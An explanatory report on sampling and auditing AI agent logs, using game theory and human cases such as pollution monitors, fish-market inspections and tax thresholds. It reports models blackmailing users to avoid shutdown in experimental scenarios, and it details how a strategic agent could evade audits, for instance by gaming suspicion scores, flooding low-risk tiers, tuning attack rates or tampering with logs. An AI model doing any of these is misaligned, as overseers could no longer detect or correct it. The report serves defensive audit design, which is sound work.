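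Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the formula assumes every item in a group contains the same amount, which is rarely quite true. This matters for agent logs because a strategic agent would look for the exceptions. If medium-risk runs could do 10 units of damage on average but some could do 50, the agent could use 28 of the 50-unit runs to do 1,400 units of damage. The company should therefore set each cap by the most damage any run in the tier could do, and move runs with unusually broad permissions to a higher tier.

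### Why suspicion scores fail against a strategic agent

The example company set its tiers using both permissions and a monitor's suspicion score. If it used the score alone, an agent with permission to do 100 units of damage could try to make its harmful runs look routine, so that the monitor placed them in the low tier. The limit of 298 harmful runs would still hold, because it already assumes the worst placement. But each of those runs could do 100 units of damage, for a total of 29,800. That is nearly 100 times the bound with enforced caps and nearly three times the bound for a uniform sample.

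Tiers based on externally enforced damage caps remain useful against a strategic agent, because the agent can enter a lightly sampled tier only by giving up the ability to do serious damage. If tiers are instead based on suspicion scores that the agent can influence, it can enter a lightly sampled tier by looking harmless, without giving up that ability, so these tiers can be worse than no tiers at all.

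For a similar reason, Sanborn calls one of the IAEA's assumptions problematic. To plan for many small falsifications, inspectors had to assume how much extra random variation the diverter would introduce, but the diverter controls that amount.

Suspicion scores are still useful for catching ordinary harm and careless agents. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a gate that chooses which actions an AI auditor reads. In two simulated multi-agent systems, auditing with the gate detected the same attacks as a full audit while using 82% and 86% less text. Each test had only ten attack runs and ten harmless ones. The paper's rule flags a log if the auditor judges any action malicious or three different actions suspicious. An agent that knew the rule and could predict the auditor's judgments could stop after two suspicious actions.

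A company can use both damage caps and suspicion scores by setting minimum sampling rates from the caps, then letting the scores raise a run's rate but never lower it. In the example, ruling out 300 units takes about 23,800 of the 28,000 reviews, which leaves about 4,200 for the most suspicious runs. An agent that avoided suspicion would escape only those extra reviews, so the 300-unit bound would not change.

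### When the caps or the tiers can fail

A damage cap is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and a misconfiguration like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would make the cap far too low. The cap on a low-risk run would also be too low if the run could write instructions or code that a high-risk agent later carried out, unless the cap included the damage the run could cause through that agent.

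The company can test its caps on a sample of runs. GateAudit has a similar problem, because it treats some test results as settled without running the tests in full. Its ordinary checks cover only the tests it runs in full, so they can't reveal errors in the rest. Panda therefore adds a random spot-check of the settled results. When 2% of them were wrong, a check of 150 detected the problem 94% of the time. Checking whether a run exceeded its permissions may be quicker than judging whether it did harm, especially if a network gateway keeps its own records. But 150 clean checks would only show that fewer than about 2% of runs broke their caps, which could still be nearly 18,000 runs in the low tier.

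An agent that can start new runs can also weaken the audit without breaking any cap. Suppose the company always reads 9,000 runs from the low tier, and the agent adds 900,000 harmless ones. The sampling rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of harmful runs that a clean audit can't rule out rises from 298 to 597. If the company keeps the rate at 1% instead, its reviewers have to read another 9,000 runs. Limiting how many runs an agent can start would reduce the problem.

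Singh argues that, when safety tests are divided into groups, an attacker can use decoys to exploit the way testers divide their effort only if the attacker can influence which cases enter the assessment. This is a different ability from hiding misbehaviour within a case. Singh's result on decoys is purely mathematical, since the planned robot experiment did not take place.

The agent can also exploit reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognise harm with probability *s*, each harmful run contributes −ln(1 − *sf*) instead of −ln(1 − *f*). If *s* is 80%, the number of harmful runs possible in the low tier rises from 298 to 372. Reviewing every run in the high tier also no longer rules out harm there. If the agent chooses a kind of sabotage that reviewers recognise only 20% of the time, up to 13 such runs could go unnoticed in the high tier, causing 1,300 units of damage in total. If reviewers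 are equally poor at recognising harm in the other tiers, the worst case over all tiers is about 1,500 units, five times the original bound.

Against a strategic agent, the company should therefore base the bound on the kind of planted harm its reviewers find hardest to recognise.

Nuclear inspectors also plan for different kinds of concealment, since someone diverting material can empty a few containers or remove a little from many. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide, explains that inspectors use quick measurements to find empty containers and more precise ones to find small losses. For a group of 200 containers with 5 kilograms each and a 50% chance of detection, its example plan has six checks for empty containers, three for partly emptied ones and one for very small losses. A log audit could likewise combine quick reviews of many runs with slow expert reviews of a few.

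### Choosing a minimum sampling rate

Damage caps protect against a strategic agent only if runs cannot exceed them. If a low-risk run could do 100 units of damage, the tiered plan's worst case would be 29,800 units instead of about 300. The company can guard against this by raising the minimum sampling rate, which lowers the number of harmful runs that could go undetected in any tier.

Suppose the team spreads half of its 28,000 reviews evenly over all the runs and uses the other half on the riskiest ones. Every run then has at least a 1.4% chance of being reviewed. The team can still read the whole high tier, and it has enough reviews left for 6% of the medium tier.

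| Plan for 28,000 reviews | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier | Ordinary harm caught | Most harmful runs possible after a clean audit | Most damage possible if the caps hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3% | 105 | 10,500 |
| Riskiest runs first | 100% | 20% | 0% | 74% | over 900,000 | over 900,000 |
| Three-tier plan | 100% | 10% | 1% | 72% | 298 | about 300 |
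| Minimum rate of 1.4% | 100% | 6% | 1.4% | 71% | 212 | about 480 |
| High tier in full, the rest evenly | 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 71% | 163 | about 1,630 |
| Set by damage caps alone | 70% | 11% | 1.2% | 51% | 248 | about 250 |

"Ordinary harm" means the 200 harmful runs in the original example, 70% of which are in the high tier. The last two columns show the worst a strategic agent could do. If the team reads the high tier in full, "clean" means it finds no harm in the other tiers. Otherwise, "clean" means it finds no harm in any tier.

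The minimum rate of 1.4% seems a good compromise. Compared with the three-tier plan, it catches only one or two fewer of the 200 ordinary harmful runs and lowers the worst-case count from 298 to 212. But if the caps hold, it raises the worst-case damage from about 300 units to 480, because it takes reviews away from the medium tier. If the caps failed completely and any run could do 100 units of damage, it would lower the worst case from 29,800 units to 21,200. A company that has tested its caps thoroughly should probably keep the three-tier plan, and one that has not should prefer the higher minimum.

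As a rough rule, spreading a share *a* of the reviews evenly over all runs keeps the worst-case number of harmful runs below about 1/*a* times that of a uniform sample. Spreading half the reviews evenly would give about twice 105, or 210. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar mixture to check labels in 300 groups of camera images. In its experiment, 40% of each group's chance of selection depends only on its size, and the rest also depends on estimates of where errors matter most or are most uncertain, so any group with unchecked images can be drawn. If the log audit spread 40% of its reviews evenly, the minimum review rate would be 1.12%, and a clean audit would leave up to 265 harmful runs possible.

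A tier can go unsampled if the total damage in it is small enough to ignore. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an audit in Yolo County that left out 11 small batches of ballots, each of which could contain at most five overstatement errors. The auditors assumed that all 11 contained as much error as possible, which used up only 0.04% of the winner's margin. Leaving out more batches would have saved work but left less room for error in the batches they did sample.

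Suppose 200,000 of the low-risk runs could each do at most 0.0001 units of damage. Even if all of them were harmful, the total would be 20 units. The company could add 20 units to its bound, leave these runs unread and skip the roughly 2,000 reviews they would get under the three-tier plan. But it would then have no useful limit on how many of them were harmful, and it couldn't learn from its reviews that the 0.0001-unit cap was wrong.

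## Setting sampling rates as a game between auditor and agent

The worst-case bounds in the previous section limit how much harm a strategic agent could have hidden from reviewers. Sampled review may also discourage the agent from trying, if it expects to lose more when reviewers catch it than it gains when they don't. Economists study this with inspection games, in which an auditor decides how often to check and the other side decides whether to break the rules. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, who argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment.

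### The deterrent rate

Suppose that in each run the agent chooses whether to cause harm and the auditor chooses whether to read the log, and neither knows the other's choice. The agent gains 1 unit if the auditor misses the harm and loses 9 if the auditor catches it. The auditor loses 1 unit for each review and 100 if it misses harm, but a review that catches harm prevents the damage. Each side's payoffs are in its own units.

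| | Auditor reads the log | Auditor does not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves | Agent 0, auditor −1 | Agent 0, auditor 0 |
| Agent causes harm | Agent −9, auditor −1 | Agent +1, auditor −100 |

If the auditor reads a random share *f* of runs, the agent's average payoff from causing harm is

(1 − *f*) × gain − *f* × loss

Behaving pays 0, so harm stops being worthwhile when *f* reaches

deterrent rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss if caught)

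The lowest sampling rate that deters the agent is its gain from an undetected harmful action divided by the sum of that gain and its loss if caught. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, this rate is 10%. With a gain of 100 and the same loss, it is 92%. A team that can read 3,000 runs out of a million has a uniform sampling rate of 0.3%, which deters an agent only if the loss is at least about 332 times the gain.

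The deterrent rate rises when reviewers miss harmful runs. If they recognise 80% of the harmful runs they read, the 10% rate rises to 12.5%. When the gain is 100, no sampling rate is high enough, because deterrence requires catching 92% of harmful runs and reviewers who read every run would still catch only 80%.

The formula also assumes that an agent loses its gain when reviewers catch it. If the agent has already sent stolen data to someone else, it may keep the gain even though it suffers the loss. The deterrent rate is then gain ÷ loss, which is 11% in the first example and impossible in the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this version for companies that handle personal data. In its model, a company complies with the law if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the total penalty.

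Low audit rates deter misconduct only when penalties are heavy. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), in which the "agents" are people applying for benefits or credit, gives two examples from existing law. China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from unlicensed exports. If a company counted all of that turnover as gain, catching 20% of cases would deter it at the lower fine, and 10% at the higher. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, catching about 4.8% of evaders would be enough.

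### Why the auditor randomises

No fixed choice works for the auditor in this game. If it never reads logs, the agent causes harm in every run. If it reads them all, the agent behaves, the reviews find nothing, and the auditor can save money by stopping. Reviewing on a fixed schedule, such as every tenth run, also fails because the agent can cause harm in the other nine.

The game is in equilibrium only when both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. In the example, the auditor reads 10% of runs and the agent causes harm in 1%. A review costs 1 and, at that rate of harm, prevents an average of 1 in damage, so the auditor gains nothing by reviewing more or less. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a game of this kind between an AI model that answers questions and another that audits it has exactly one equilibrium, in which both models randomise.

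In this equilibrium, a heavier penalty does not reduce harm. Raising the agent's loss from 9 to 99 cuts the review rate from 10% to 1%, but the agent still causes harm in 1% of runs, because that rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues warn that in training AI models, stronger penalties discourage misbehaviour but also weaken the incentive to audit.

### Announcing the rate but not the draws

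The auditor can do much better by committing to a rate before the agent acts. If it announces that it will read slightly more than 10% of runs, and the agent believes it, the agent's best response is to behave in every run. The auditor then loses about 0.1 per run, all of it from reviewing, compared with an average of 1 per run in the equilibrium without commitment.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The commitment is hard to keep because once the agent behaves in every run, reviews cost money and find no harmful actions, so a company under pressure will be tempted to skip some. Publishing how many logs reviewers read each month would make skipped reviews harder to hide.

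Commitment also changes the effect of penalties. Das and colleagues prove that when the auditor commits in advance, raising the penalty or making audits cheaper can only help the auditor, because it need not weaken its plan when the agent's incentives change. They also assume that people who are indifferent between honesty and cheating do whatever is worse for the auditor. The agent in the example would therefore cause harm at a rate of exactly 10%, so a company should set the rate somewhat higher.

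An auditor could instead keep the rate secret and hope that the agent overestimates it, but an agent that underestimates the rate will cause harm that an announced rate would have prevented. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) argues that an audit, like an encryption method, should work even when the adversary knows how it operates.

The auditor must keep secret which runs reviewers will read until the agent has acted, as in the audits described earlier. If the agent knew which 10% of runs they would read, it would behave well in those and cause harm in the other 90%. Revealing the selection in advance never helps an auditor whose sampling rate is already high enough to deter harm.

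### Dividing a limited number of audits

Most auditors have to protect many things at once. Blocki and colleagues model a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit one of several targets, such as record accesses, and chooses the probability of auditing each one. It also chooses how severely to punish an employee it catches, but heavy punishment harms the hospital too by creating a fearful workplace. The employee sees these probabilities and the punishment, then picks the most attractive target.

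Suppose an employee could misuse record A, which is worth 3 to them, or record B, which is worth 1. If the punishment is 1, the hospital can make the two equally attractive by auditing A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, but the employee still expects to gain 1/3 from misusing either. Deterring misuse of both requires a punishment of about 1.73, at which the deterrent audit rates, 63% for A and 37% for B, add up to exactly one audit.

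To find the best plan in general, Blocki and colleagues solve a separate problem for each target. They assume that the employee attacks that target, find the best audit probabilities and punishment that make no other target more attractive, and then choose the best solution across all targets. Each problem is hard because it multiplies the audit probability by the punishment. Trying punishments at very fine intervals takes too long, and a search that repeatedly halves the range can miss the best punishment.

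The paper's method relies on a property of the best plan: every other target is either unaudited or exactly as attractive as the one the employee attacks. This reduces each problem to finding the roots of a polynomial. The exact answer can be irrational, like the punishment of √3, or about 1.73, above, so the method approximates it to any chosen precision. The paper proves a bound on the running time for each problem that grows with the fifth power of the number of targets. That is far too slow if a million runs are treated as separate targets, but practical for a handful of tiers.

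*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff. The method tries a series of punishment levels and solves a simpler problem at each. It limits how much each group of auditors can cover together instead of tracking every pairing of auditor and target. This made the calculation up to three times faster for audit games and over 100 times faster for related games without a choice of punishment.

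Such restrictions matter for agent logs too. If only one reviewer can judge cybersecurity work and has time for 500 of the 2,000 cybersecurity runs, the sampling rate for those runs is 25%, however many other reviewers the company hires. If the agent loses 9 when caught, this rate deters only harm worth up to 3 to the agent.

In the three-tier example, suppose the agent gains as much from a harmful run as the damage it does, using the earlier damage caps of 1 in the low tier, 10 in the medium tier and 100 in the high tier. The company's total budget has to be large enough to reach the deterrent rate in every tier, or the agent will move to a tier where the review rate is too low.

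| Loss if caught | Low tier (900,000 runs) | Medium tier (90,000) | High tier (10,000) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 53% | 92% | about 147,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.1% | 50% | about 22,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | about 2,700 |

A team that reads 3,000 logs could therefore deter harm in every tier if its reviewers missed nothing and the agent lost 1,000 units when caught. But deterrence fails completely if the company has overestimated the loss. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, nearly 3,000 runs in the low tier could be harmful even after a clean audit. A company should not lower its sampling rates based on a loss it has only assumed.

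### Choosing which alerts to investigate

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patients' electronic records about 1.8 million times on a working day, and software raises more than 30,000 alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies which of these alerts privacy officers should investigate. The auditor has a fixed budget and groups the alerts by type, such as an employee opening the record of a neighbour or of someone with the same last name. It caps spending on each type and randomly chooses the order in which to work through the types. Each potential violator knows this plan and chooses which patient's record to misuse, if any.

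Finding the best plan is computationally hard even when the order is fixed. Yan and colleagues start with generous caps and shrink them step by step. For each set of caps, they build a small collection of orders, adding a new one only if it lowers the violators' expected gain. In a small artificial example, the search came within 1% of the best plan on average while trying about 2.5% of the possible caps.

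They then used 28 days of the hospital's records, with seven types of alert averaging about 420 a day in total. The test covered 2,500 possible accesses by 50 employees, all of whom the model treated as potential violators. With a budget of 90 alerts a day, about 21% of the average, the plan deterred all 50. In a second test, on 1,000 credit applications, the plan also deterred all the violators within the range of budgets tested.

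The auditor did very badly in both tests when it investigated the most harmful types of alert first, because violators could predict the order and choose a type that the auditor would not reach. A team that reads only the transcripts with the highest suspicion scores has the same problem.

The 21% figure is specific to the payoffs Yan and colleagues chose and to their assumption that violators are perfectly rational. Even the least tempting type of alert was worth 10 to a violator, against a penalty of 15 and a cost of 1 for trying. With those values, the simple formula gives a deterrent rate of 36% for that type alone.

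An auditor that cannot reach the deterrent rate may still deter some misuse by giving warnings. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes software that can warn an employee who requests a record that the access may be investigated. The employee can then withdraw the request. Suppose a hospital can audit only 5% of requests but needs to audit 10% to deter misuse. It can show the warning on a random half of requests and carry out all its audits among those. A warned employee who intends misuse then faces a 10% chance of an audit and withdraws, so the hospital prevents half of the violations instead of none.

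If the auditor revealed exactly which 5% it would audit, it would prevent only 5% of improper accesses. The warning works better because it reveals something about the draw but not the result. The drawback is that honest staff also see the warning, and some may give up on records they need. In experiments based on more than 10 million real accesses and 26,000 alerts, the auditor consistently did better with warnings than without them, even after accounting for this harm.

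### Raising the rate after suspicious behaviour

A company might also adjust its sampling rates as results come in. Das and colleagues find that this doesn't help in their setting, where an auditor who sees everyone's claims before setting the rates does no better than one who fixes them in advance. But their proof assumes that no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. If one AI model does all million runs, its copies may all respond the same way, so the result may not apply.

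Basing the audit rate on an individual's record is more promising. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models providers of AI computation who post a deposit and lose it if an audit shows that they cheated. When the deposit is small, no constant audit rate deters cheating, but a rate that rises with a provider's suspicion score can. An honest provider's score falls to zero, so the auditor normally audits it only at a low baseline rate. For AI agents, the company would have to attach the score to something that persists across runs, such as the model version or the account the agent uses.

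### What an AI agent loses when reviewers catch it

An employee who is caught may lose their job and income. An AI agent might face shutdown, retraining or the loss of some permissions, but nobody has measured how much these matter to an agent compared with what it could gain. The run has also usually ended by the time someone reads the log. If the agent's only aim was to finish its task, later punishment is no loss to it, so the loss in the formula is zero and the deterrent rate is 100%.

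In experimental scenarios reported by Anthropic, models from several companies acted as though shutdown were a loss and would blackmail a user to avoid it. The scenarios were artificial and do not show how large the loss is. Strong aversion to shutdown could help deter harmful actions, but it also gives an agent a reason to tamper with the logs.

Retraining can work without the agent anticipating anything. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write code while another model audited its answers, and kept adjusting the rewards for both. This reduced false answers by 52% compared with the best alternative they tested. The experiment is good evidence that auditing can shape behaviour during training, but it did not involve an agent deliberately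 hiding harm.

Companies also have a reason not to punish everything a monitor finds. Anthropic does not train its models directly against its monitors, because a model could learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving better elsewhere. Its staff decide how much effort to spend on each strange behaviour they find, and are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. Detection deters an agent only if the company acts on what it finds. Anthropic may undo the damage, search for similar actions, add security measures or change its training, but it said in its April 2026 risk update that it had not evaluated how well such investigations work.

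Another weakness of shutdown as a penalty is that it can happen only once. Suppose the company reviews a random 10% of last month's runs, and the agent gains 1 from every harmful run that reviewers miss but suffers a single loss of 9 if they catch any. One harmful run gains it nothing on average. But if it causes harm in 100 runs, reviewers miss about 90 of them, so the agent gains about 90 and loses only 9. The company would have to review about 91% of runs to deter this.

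If catching one harmful run instead leads the company to search all the agent's other runs and undo the harm in every one, a 10% sampling rate is enough again, however many harmful runs there were. Thorough investigation can therefore deter more than a large increase in sampling, but only for harm that the company can find and reverse.

### Whether repeat attempts give an agent away

Anthropic argued in its April 2026 report that a model willing to attack would probably attack again. This argument assumes that copies of the model decide roughly independently at each opportunity and cannot arrange for exactly one of them to act. It does not require the agent to fear being caught.

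With *n* opportunities and a probability *p* of attacking at each, the chance of exactly one attack is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of attacking exactly once is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. It is 50% for two opportunities, 44% for three and 39% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, the 37% given earlier, as the number grows. A model trying to attack exactly once would therefore fail at least 63% of the time when it has many opportunities, either by never attacking or by attacking more than once.

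Anthropic's report misprints the chance of no attacks or at least two as (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of exactly one. The correct formula is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. The report's percentages are right, so the misprint does not affect its argument.

A more serious problem is that the 63% includes the cases in which the model never attacks. At the rate that makes a single attack most likely, the model never attacks about 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time and attacks at least twice 26% of the time, so 58% of the cases with any attack have only one. The calculation therefore does not show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. That is true only if the model averages at least about 1.3 attacks over all its opportunities.

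Whether repeated attacks expose the model depends mostly on what share of them the company catches. The table compares reviewing a 1% sample of runs without missing anything to using the running example's monitoring pipeline, which catches 58% of harmful runs. It assumes that the model has many opportunities to attack and that the chance of catching each attack is independent of the others.

| Average number of attacks | Exactly one attack | Two or more | Company catches at least one at 1% | At 58% |
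|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 1% | 44% |
| 3 | 15% | 80% | 3% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.05% | over 99.9% | 10% | 99.7% |

If a model attacks exactly twice, a 1% sample catches at least one attack with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The model would have to attack 69 times before the company had an even chance of catching it. Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable only where AI monitors read most of the traffic, as they do for its most common agent software. The controls Anthropic is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards matter for the same reason.

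Anthropic also doubts that a model could tune its rate of attack precisely. But *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (March 2026) found that frontier models can hold an action to a very low chosen rate. Anthropic also excludes from the independence assumption attacks in which the first success changes the model's weights or instructions to discourage later attacks. A model that managed such an attack would leave reviewers only one harmful run to find.

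## How people and AI agents have behaved under known audit plans

In game models, anyone who knows an audit plan looks for its gaps. Economists have tested this assumption on polluters, market vendors, taxpayers and village officials, usually by comparing official records with a measurement that the audited people could not influence. There is less evidence on AI agents, and much of it concerns whether models can tell a test from real use.

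### Pollution on days without monitoring

Under the US Clean Air Act, monitoring sites measure particulate pollution (small particles in outdoor air). Counties that exceed the national limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Running a site every day costs about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure only every sixth day. It publishes the dates before each year begins.

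Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at sites monitored one day in six. The main comparison covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution stayed level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day.

| Sites | How much higher pollution was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitoring one day in six | 1.6% |
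| The same, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| The same, after a month far below the limit | No detectable gap |
| Monitoring one day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitoring every day | No detectable gap on the six-day calendar |
| Over 800 sites for other pollutants, mostly on the six-day calendar but with no legal limit | No detectable gap |

The schedule was clearly being exploited, because the gap also closed when sites shut down. Zou thinks local governments probably helped coordinate the response, since factories would struggle to do so alone. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. That difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings probably explain only part of the gap.

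The average gap was only 1.6%, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the gap was largest when a county was close to breaking the rules. If ground-level pollution followed the satellite readings, a 7% gap would put the true average about 5.8% above the monitor's figure, and a county that appeared to be just within the limit could be over it.

A company that reviewed agent logs on fixed days would encourage the same response. The EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because random dates would have cost more to administer, but a company can draw stored logs at random at almost no cost.

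### Inspections that vendors could predict

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In 2015, the national fisheries service let researchers set its inspection schedule. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned 83 groups of market vendors to receive inspections and 23 to receive none. Each group moved between several street markets on fixed weekdays. Inspectors visited some groups on the same days every week and others on days that varied. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

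Mystery shoppers made about 900 visits to check whether they could buy hake. The share of stalls selling it fell by 36 percentage points during the month even without inspections. Unpredictable inspections reduced that share by a further 19 points, while predictable ones reduced it by 6, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Vendors exploited the schedule by selling more at markets where they had not met an inspector and on weekdays when they had not met one. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the main result because the fisheries service chose which markets in each group to visit.

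More frequent inspections may have been less effective. Weekly visits cut sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7, though this difference could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned from each visit how inspectors searched. Some began hiding hake in coolers behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said it was caught legally in August, an excuse that inspectors tended to accept. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks.

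The tricks also spread to uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, where 4% of vendors used them. No vendor did in uninspected markets farther away. Counting only the hake on display would have overstated the effect of inspections, which cut sales of visible fresh hake by about 18 points but sales of hake in any form by only 13, a drop that was not statistically significant.

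A separate campaign of letters, flyers and posters asked shoppers not to buy hake in September. It also cut sales by about 13 points, and vendors did not respond by hiding fish. The campaign worked by reducing what vendors could gain from selling hake, so they had less reason to hide it. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is probably removing the opportunity for harm, for example by withdrawing permission to send files outside the company.

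The paper's model also includes a case where predictability helps. An inspector with too few visits to deter sales in every market does better in the long run by concentrating them on one market and deterring sales there. A team that can read 3,000 of a million logs may be in that position, but if it concentrated its review, it would have no evidence about the runs it ignored.

### Firms that stayed below a threshold

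In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. It has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they are more experienced. Tax rates and reporting rules are the same on both sides of the threshold, so firms just above and just below it differ mainly in how closely the authority monitors them.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. Enforcement was stricter above €6 million, and far more firms reported revenue just below that threshold than a smooth curve fitted to the distribution predicted. Firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. That average includes many firms that did not respond to the threshold. Those that did respond cut their reported revenue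 by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. The published version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), also concludes that firms stayed below the threshold to avoid the stricter enforcement.

Here, the audited firms exploited the tier, and they seem to have done so mostly through false reporting rather than by producing less. If they had produced less, their spending on materials and on wages should both have shifted in the same direction relative to revenue at the threshold, but the two shifted in opposite directions. Firms also showed no sign of staying below another threshold, although doing so would have cut their corporate tax rate by five percentage points, so they apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about getting the lower rate.

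The response was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, which gives auditors a second record to compare with the seller's. Extra auditors are therefore a bigger threat to a firm whose customers keep such records, and would likewise be a bigger threat to an AI agent if a network gateway also logged its actions.

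The main lesson for agent logs is that those under review may be able to lower their tier if they control the figure that determines it. Spanish firms reported their own revenue, and some anecdotal evidence suggests that firms also split into several companies to stay small. If a company set tiers by an agent's own description of its task, the agent could similarly understate the risk or divide one large job into several small runs. Tiers based on enforced permissions avoid the understatement, but the company would also have to limit what a series of small runs can do together.

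The Spanish threshold also became less useful over time. It stayed at €6 million while the economy grew, so the number of firms in the unit rose from 11,107 to 34,923 between 1995 and 2007, with little change in staff. A high-risk tier for agents could similarly grow too large for reviewers to read everything in it as companies give more agents broad permissions.

### Audits that everyone expected

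Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making audits certain. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, where the government's audit agency would normally have audited about 4% of the projects. Olken randomly chose 283 of the villages and had officials there told, before construction began, that their project would be audited.

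To measure theft separately, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. They combined these estimates with surveys of prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent. About 28% of the money was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19% in villages with it. Across several versions of the analysis, the reduction was about eight percentage points, or 30%.

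These villages could not exploit a schedule or a tier. The threat of an audit alone seems to have caused the improvement, because villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages they had not yet visited.

But nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Criminal prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits worked best in villages whose head faced an election within two years, where missing spending fell to an estimated 6%. In log-audit terms, the sampling rate was 100%, but reviewers could prove little of the harm and the usual penalty was weak.

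Some officials may also have switched to a form of corruption that auditors did not check. In villages with a guaranteed audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village government officials were 8 points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work. Olken finds some evidence that favouritism explains this hiring better than officials trusting their relatives to do a good job.

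Reviewers who read every log would leave a similar gap if they looked only for certain kinds of harm. An agent that knew they checked for deleted files but not for misleading reports could cause harm by writing misleading reports.

### Random inspections that missed the worst polluters

Unpredictable inspections are not always effective. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in India in which researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. According to the research centre J-PAL, the regulator had to allocate the extra visits among these plants at random. Compliance with the pollution rules rose only slightly.

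The plants do not appear to have exploited a schedule or a tier. The extra inspections mostly went to plants where they made little difference. Duflo and colleagues found that when the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. The regulator also reserved most of its penalties for extreme polluters. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group.

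In the study's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on a model of how plants and the regulator behave, but it is consistent with the earlier example, in which sampling by risk caught far more ordinary harm than uniform sampling. It is no reason to avoid using random samples to measure harm, especially as the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution.

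### When the audited party keeps the records

People can also exploit an audit by changing what it records. In the US, local authorities run many of the pollution monitors in their own areas. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that someone had switched them off strategically, and found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

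China automated its air monitoring because it suspected local tampering. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared reported pollution just before and after each city switched. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier overnight in so many cities, so the earlier figures were probably far too low.

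The 35% jump is much larger than the 1.6% gap Zou found in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a company should secure its logs before refining its sampling rates, because even a precise estimate from falsified records measures what was recorded rather than what happened.

### Whether AI models recognise and react to observation

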